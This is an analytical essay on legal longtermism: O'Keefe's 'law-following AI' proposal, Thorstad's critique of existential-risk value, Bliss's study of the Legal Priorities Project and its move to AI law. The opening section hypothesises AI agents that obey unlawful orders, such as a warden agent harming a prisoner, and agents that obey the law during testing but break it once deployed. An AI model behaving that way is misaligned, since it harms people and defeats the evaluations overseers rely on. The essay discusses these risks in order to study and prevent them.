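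O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is strongest in government. A human official can refuse an unlawful order, which hinders an aspiring tyrant. Replacing officials with AI agents that would obey such orders would remove that check. It could also leave victims with nobody to sue. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating a constitutional right. If the warden is an AI agent, the relevant statute doesn't apply because the agent is not a "person", the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune.

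They propose testing agents before they get such jobs. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, would make this a condition of giving agents any government power. The longer article adds backup measures, such as letting courts set aside regulatory orders that come from henchmen and letting government agents refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a certificate. O'Keefe and colleagues are much less sure about private developers. They worry that requiring approval for every agent could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty, and suggest that disclosure rules might be enough.

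Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, which works badly for rules that depend on words like "reasonable". Today's AI models can read statutes and court decisions directly. An agent could look up the law, keep track of changes to it and ask a lawyer about hard cases.

But an AI system that understands the law may still break it, and nobody knows how to make one reliably obey any set of constraints. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current alignment techniques frequently fail in leading models. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critique of their article, examines the proposal's technical feasibility as well as its legal basis. The most worrying possibility is that an agent obeys the law during testing and breaks it once deployed. O'Keefe and colleagues can fairly reply that governments should demand proof first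 because agents are unreliable, but the scheme then depends on the quality of the test. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt and Caputo, 2026) still lists evaluations of legal compliance in real-world settings among the things researchers need to create.

Some critics think developers should encode what people want directly instead of making AI follow the law. In the comments on O'Keefe's first post, *Law-Following AI 1*, one reader argued that an AI system that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. O'Keefe replied that the system need only follow a defined set of laws. The 2025 article gives a better answer, that somebody must decide what people want, and at present AI companies do. In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and many people concluded that the company was imposing its staff's politics.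 Laws at least come from elected legislatures, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean.

That argument depends on the quality of the legislature. An agent that follows the law would refuse to help with an illegal coup, but it might well serve a ruler who had changed the law first. O'Keefe and colleagues limit their claim about legitimacy to republics, and they don't say that law should be the only constraint on AI beyond loyalty to its user. Still, a permanent dictatorship is one of the outcomes that longtermists fear most, and this tool would block only some of the routes to it.

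O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open which laws should bind an AI agent. They would start with the core of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and might let agents take some legal risks. Many crimes require intent, which is hard to establish in a machine. For now, they treat an agent as breaking the law if a human who did similar things would probably be breaking it.

Unlike O'Keefe's original posts, the article doesn't base its case on the long-term future. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the argument that misaligned AI could threaten humanity's survival, but say that their proposal "in no way depends" on it, because widespread lawbreaking by AI would be bad enough on its own. This makes the proposal easier for people who reject longtermism to accept, but it also means that the article doesn't try to show how much the proposal would reduce existential risk. An AI agent that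 reliably obeyed the criminal law would not kill anyone, but building one would require solving a large part of the alignment problem.

More than forty scholars, mainly from law and computer science, discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, though the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) are not meant as a statement of consensus. Winter has also recommended to the European Parliament that it require AI systems to follow the law, according to the institute's *Annual Report 2025*.

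## Is the programme too speculative for legal academia?

Legal longtermism asks lawyers, who mostly argue about things that have already happened to identifiable people, to work on catastrophes that may never happen, on behalf of people who may never exist. Nobody seems to have published a signed article arguing that the programme is too speculative for a law school, though it is easy to imagine a law professor making that objection. The closest published criticism has other targets, mainly longtermist philosophy and climate lawsuits, and only part of it applies to LPP.

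### Can anyone foresee a law's effects over centuries?

Philosophers distinguish two worries about foresight. One is cluelessness, that nobody can tell whether an action will make the distant future better or worse, and the other is washing out, that an action's effects may shrink over time until they no longer matter. The survey of legal academics doesn't resolve either worry, but Bliss gives a good reply to the second, which is that extinction is permanent, so the effects of preventing it don't fade in the usual way.

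The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this permanence is worth less than it seems. In Thorstad's simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. If r is 20%, the expected value of the whole future is only four centuries' worth, because humanity probably won't last long. Now suppose that a law cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. It lowers the chance of extinction by f × r, and surviving the century is worth v/r, so the law is worth

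f × r × v/r = f × v.

Removing this century's risk completely would be worth one century of human life, whether the risk had been 20% or 2%, because the level of risk cancels out in the calculation.

Even long-lasting laws add only modest value if existential risk stays high. Thorstad accepts that institutions founded today could reduce risk for several centuries, but even cutting the risk to zero for N centuries adds only N centuries' worth of value. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century, from 20% to 18%, adds about 0.56 of one century's value. The gains are larger if later centuries are more valuable than this one, but they are still modest while the risk is high. Longtermists usually get enormous values by assuming that humanity is in a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk later. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this is weak.

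Thorstad criticises the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but accepts that it may still be valuable. By the same formula, a law that cut this century's risk by a thousandth would be worth a thousandth of a century, or about five weeks of life for everyone on Earth, and few statutes do as much good. Lawyers therefore still have a reason to work on preventing extinction, but the argument weakens the case for putting that work ahead of everything else.

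The formula also assumes that the law lowers the risk, but the law might raise it. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson has a related concern about calls to "future-proof" the law against AI and deepfakes. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary, *'Law Proofing the Future,' by Gregory M. Dickinson*, he thinks the future needs protection from the law instead. That isn't a criticism of longtermism, but a longtermist statute whose drafters misjudged a new technology would be a good example of the danger.

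The lawyers Bliss interviewed had a partial answer to cluelessness. They admitted nobody knows what people will value in a few centuries, but supposed that those people would want the necessities of life and the freedom to make their own choices. On this view, present law should avoid irreversible outcomes and leave other choices to future generations. This is a good reason to prevent extinction, but a legislator can't use it to work out which of two AI bills would make extinction less likely.

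### Can courts work with claims about the future?

Courts normally need a concrete harm and a standard that a judge can apply. Critics of climate litigation doubt that appeals to future generations provide either. "The Struggle Is Now", an April 2025 post on Verfassungsblog, calls the legal use of future generations unclear and inconsistent, although it agrees that protecting the planet for them is crucial. "No standing before the law", in the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, similarly argues that in environmental cases intergenerational justice is useful for making policy but harmful when parties argue it before a judge.

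In *Bending the Arc of Law*, Cheong treats this as a conflict between moral demands and legal positivism, the view that what counts as law depends on what authorities have laid down, not on its moral merit. Cheong thinks courts can reconcile the two, and examines three strategies for litigants: asking judges to interpret existing rights dynamically, relying on constitutional clauses about future generations, and using procedures that give those generations a representative. In *Future Generations in Climate Litigation*, Drigo reports a surge in courts addressing future generations in climate cases. In March 2026, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights was considering a request for an advisory opinion on climate change, which could decide whether the "peoples" protected by the African Charter include those not yet born.

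All of this concerns climate change, and LPP's members saw that it would be difficult to extend to other risks. They told Bliss that judges might struggle with probabilities because few have quantitative training. During Bliss's fieldwork, LPP hired a Costa Rican human rights lawyer, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer to plan impact litigation, which aims to bring about change beyond the individual client's case. The team soon turned towards advice on legislation and regulation. LPP argued in internal documents that even a defeat in court could educate the public and attract funding. That may be true, but it is as much a reason to seek publicity as to sue.

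Legislatures, like regulators, can act without a claimant. In 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Bliss describes as requiring federal agencies to assess and mitigate existential risk, defined in terms of human extinction. So the objection about concrete harms is strong against lawsuits over AI or engineered pandemics, but weak against most of what LPP did.

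### Bliss's study of the lawyers

Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, observed 59 of LPP's online meetings over five months in 2021 and 2022. Over three years, Bliss also interviewed 53 people from LPP and other organisations, attended more than twenty conferences and workshops, and read internal documents. Bliss aimed to describe how these lawyers think and work rather than to test a hypothesis.

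Bliss was also close to the group. The Legal Priorities Project's review of 2022 lists Bliss as a senior research fellow on a one-year residency and includes the study among LPP's own papers. The Institute for Law & AI still named Bliss as a research affiliate in its 2025 report. In the study, Bliss reports inviting participants to comment on a draft and concedes that the warm relationship "likely colors" some of the interpretations. Outsiders can check little of the study because most of the interviewees are anonymous and the internal documents are private.

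Bliss calls LPP's approach the "priorities methodology". After choosing a problem by its importance, neglectedness and tractability, members worked backwards from their goal. One internal document gave that goal as a world in which humanity's long-term potential is safe. LPP admitted this was "far too vague to guide our decision-making", so members asked what had to happen first. Policymakers would need to know and value research on existential risk. For that, LPP needed relationships with policymakers, and before that, with organisations already working with them.

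The last step was to compare each project with what would happen without it. For example, LPP's members debated at length whether commenting on a UN declaration on future generations would change anything and how else they could use the time.

Bliss found that they followed this method closely, but did not measure whether it reduced any risk, which would be very hard to do. One interviewee said that cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to 10% would be a major win, but nobody could observe that change or trace it to a legal memo. Lawyers trying to prevent extinction may never get the evidence of a bad strategy that other lawyers get from repeatedly losing cases.

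The group's habits of argument guarded against some mistakes, but they can't replace evidence about results. Members asked for rounds of counterarguments and distrusted anyone who sounded too certain. Richard Posner complained in 2004 that lawyers handle catastrophic risks badly because their training teaches them to argue for a side instead of testing claims, and Bliss presents LPP as the exception Posner hoped for.

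### Who holds these lawyers to account?

Unlike ordinary clients, future people can't complain about their lawyer or hire another one. Some interviewees therefore denied that they represented future generations at all. One proposed "internal accountability", meaning that the group would answer to its own moral reasoning and its commitment to having the most impact. This is candid, but the same people would be doing the work and judging it. Bliss cites the legal scholar Derrick Bell, who criticised civil rights lawyers for pursuing school integration when Black families in the South cared more about the quality of the schools. Unlike future people, those families could tell their lawyers what they wanted.

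One interviewee thought it might be "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of people alive today, because they are biased against thinking about unlikely risks. Most interviewees wanted to answer to living people as well. Doing so would provide an outside check, but mainly on the parts of the work that affect the present.

The complaint about present injustice is also about whom the lawyers serve. Reich and Manuali (2023), in *The Long, Long, Long Run*, ask whether thinking so far ahead means giving "short shrift to the present". They ask this about longtermism in general, but LPP's members applied the question to their own budget. They noted that $5,000 spent on an event about future generations could instead save a child from a preventable illness. At that price, the roughly $1.1 million that LPP spent in 2022 could have saved about 220 lives. To save as many lives in expectation,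 counting only the eight billion people alive today, LPP would have had to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 36 million. Nobody can show whether LPP achieved even that small a reduction.

The lawyers mainly replied that pandemics and AI disasters would also hurt living people, and probably the poorest most. Some diplomats from poorer countries remained wary of proposals on existential risk, partly because the idea came from rich countries. In Nairobi, an LPP member taught an eleven-week course to about sixty law students, some of whom at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous" beside poverty, hunger and corruption. By the end, according to the teacher's survey, the students rated far-future people as the cause deserving most concern. The idea can evidently persuade people outside rich countries, but the students' answers may be biased because their own teacher ran the survey.

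Bliss recommends that the movement recruit more widely, including people who have lived with serious injustice, and adapt as it grows while keeping a core committed to the method. Bliss leaves open whether it should become a mass movement. Movements usually grow through strong emotions and a shared identity, and these lawyers distrusted both because either could distort the choice of priorities.

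### How the programme fared

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) drew interest from legal academics when it advertised four senior research posts in early 2022. It received 79 applications, 38 of them from full, associate or assistant professors, and hired one person, Matthijs Maas. LPP explained that most applicants were still very new to its priorities. That would be expected if the field was neglected, but also if experienced scholars had seen no reason to enter it.

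Publishing went better. With the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers, LPP had seven peer-reviewed papers accepted in 2022, so editors and reviewers did not rule the subject out. Students were interested too. A one-week summer institute drew 473 applications, 85% of them from people with little or no previous exposure to longtermism.

In late 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, had pledged much of his fortune, once valued at $29 billion, to reducing existential risk. Bliss describes how journalists and academics ridiculed existential risk as a billionaire's fantasy, or as public relations for a fraudster. The fraud did not affect whether the arguments for legal longtermism were sound, but LPP found that legal academics and policymakers became less receptive to openly longtermist work.

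ChatGPT came out at about the same time and increased interest in AI. In its review of 2022, LPP gave this as one reason for changing course. It also expected transformative AI much sooner than it previously had, and saw growing agreement among researchers on useful measures, such as safety evaluations and controls on computing power. It expected diminishing returns from further work on general protection for future generations.

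LPP therefore decided to concentrate on AI and on US law, since an American company seemed most likely to build such systems. It planned to write more reports for officials, do less research like its surveys of law professors, and start no new major projects on general legal protection for future generations.

The claim about diminishing returns is the least convincing of these reasons. LPP said it had already had notable success in arguing that such protection is common sense, but its surveys supported only a mild version of that view, and courts had hardly begun to enforce the constitutional clauses. Most of the problem remained, even if the easier work was finished.

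### From legal longtermism to AI law

LPP later became the Institute for Law & AI. In 2025, the institute grew from 20 to 28 staff and spent $5.1 million. Applications for its research fellowships rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025, partly because it added a winter programme, but the summer fellowship alone drew 4,971.

Much of its work is now ordinary legal advice. Winter advised the European AI Office on the safety and security chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The institute also briefed congressional staff on a proposal to suspend state AI laws, and argued that the proposal raised problems under the Byrd Rule, which limits what the Senate can include in certain budget bills.

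The institute's theme for 2026 is "radical optionality". Winter says that governments may stifle innovation if they regulate AI too early, but may lose control if they wait. The proposed solution is to prepare governments to act later, by giving regulators the information, skills and legal authority to respond as they learn more. For example, one of the institute's reports considers how the US government could quickly bring in technical experts during a national security crisis involving AI.

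This is a sensible response to cluelessness, because a government can benefit from having experts on call without knowing which danger will arrive. But waiting can close off options, for instance if a dangerous model spreads before anyone acts. Flexible powers are also useful to bad governments. Alan Rozenshtein, a visiting fellow at the institute, has warned that AI could remove human constraints on the US presidency and concentrate power there.

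### Did the group concede the objection?

LPP was arguably just applying its own method when it moved to AI. Its 2021 agenda called its framework "potentially ever-evolving", and the move came after it revised its view of how tractable the problem was. According to LawAI's own account, the group explored several problems before concluding that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time.

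However, a method this flexible can justify almost any change after it is made. If an audience dislikes an idea, work on it becomes less tractable, so anyone following the method should work on something else even if the idea is right. The institute now describes its mission as promoting "security, welfare, and the rule of law" in the age of AI, with no mention of future generations. Winter, a founder of legal longtermism, writes in a letter in the 2025 report that decisions in the coming years will plausibly shape humanity's trajectory "for decades to come", which is a short horizon for a longtermist.

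The group seems to have conceded that openly longtermist scholarship was a poor way to influence law, at least after FTX, but not that existential risk is too speculative to guide its choice of work. Moving away from that scholarship also brought it some of the feedback it had lacked. Senate officials can reject a reading of the Byrd Rule within weeks, and regulators can tell the institute that its advice is unworkable, but neither can tell it whether that advice has made extinction less likely.
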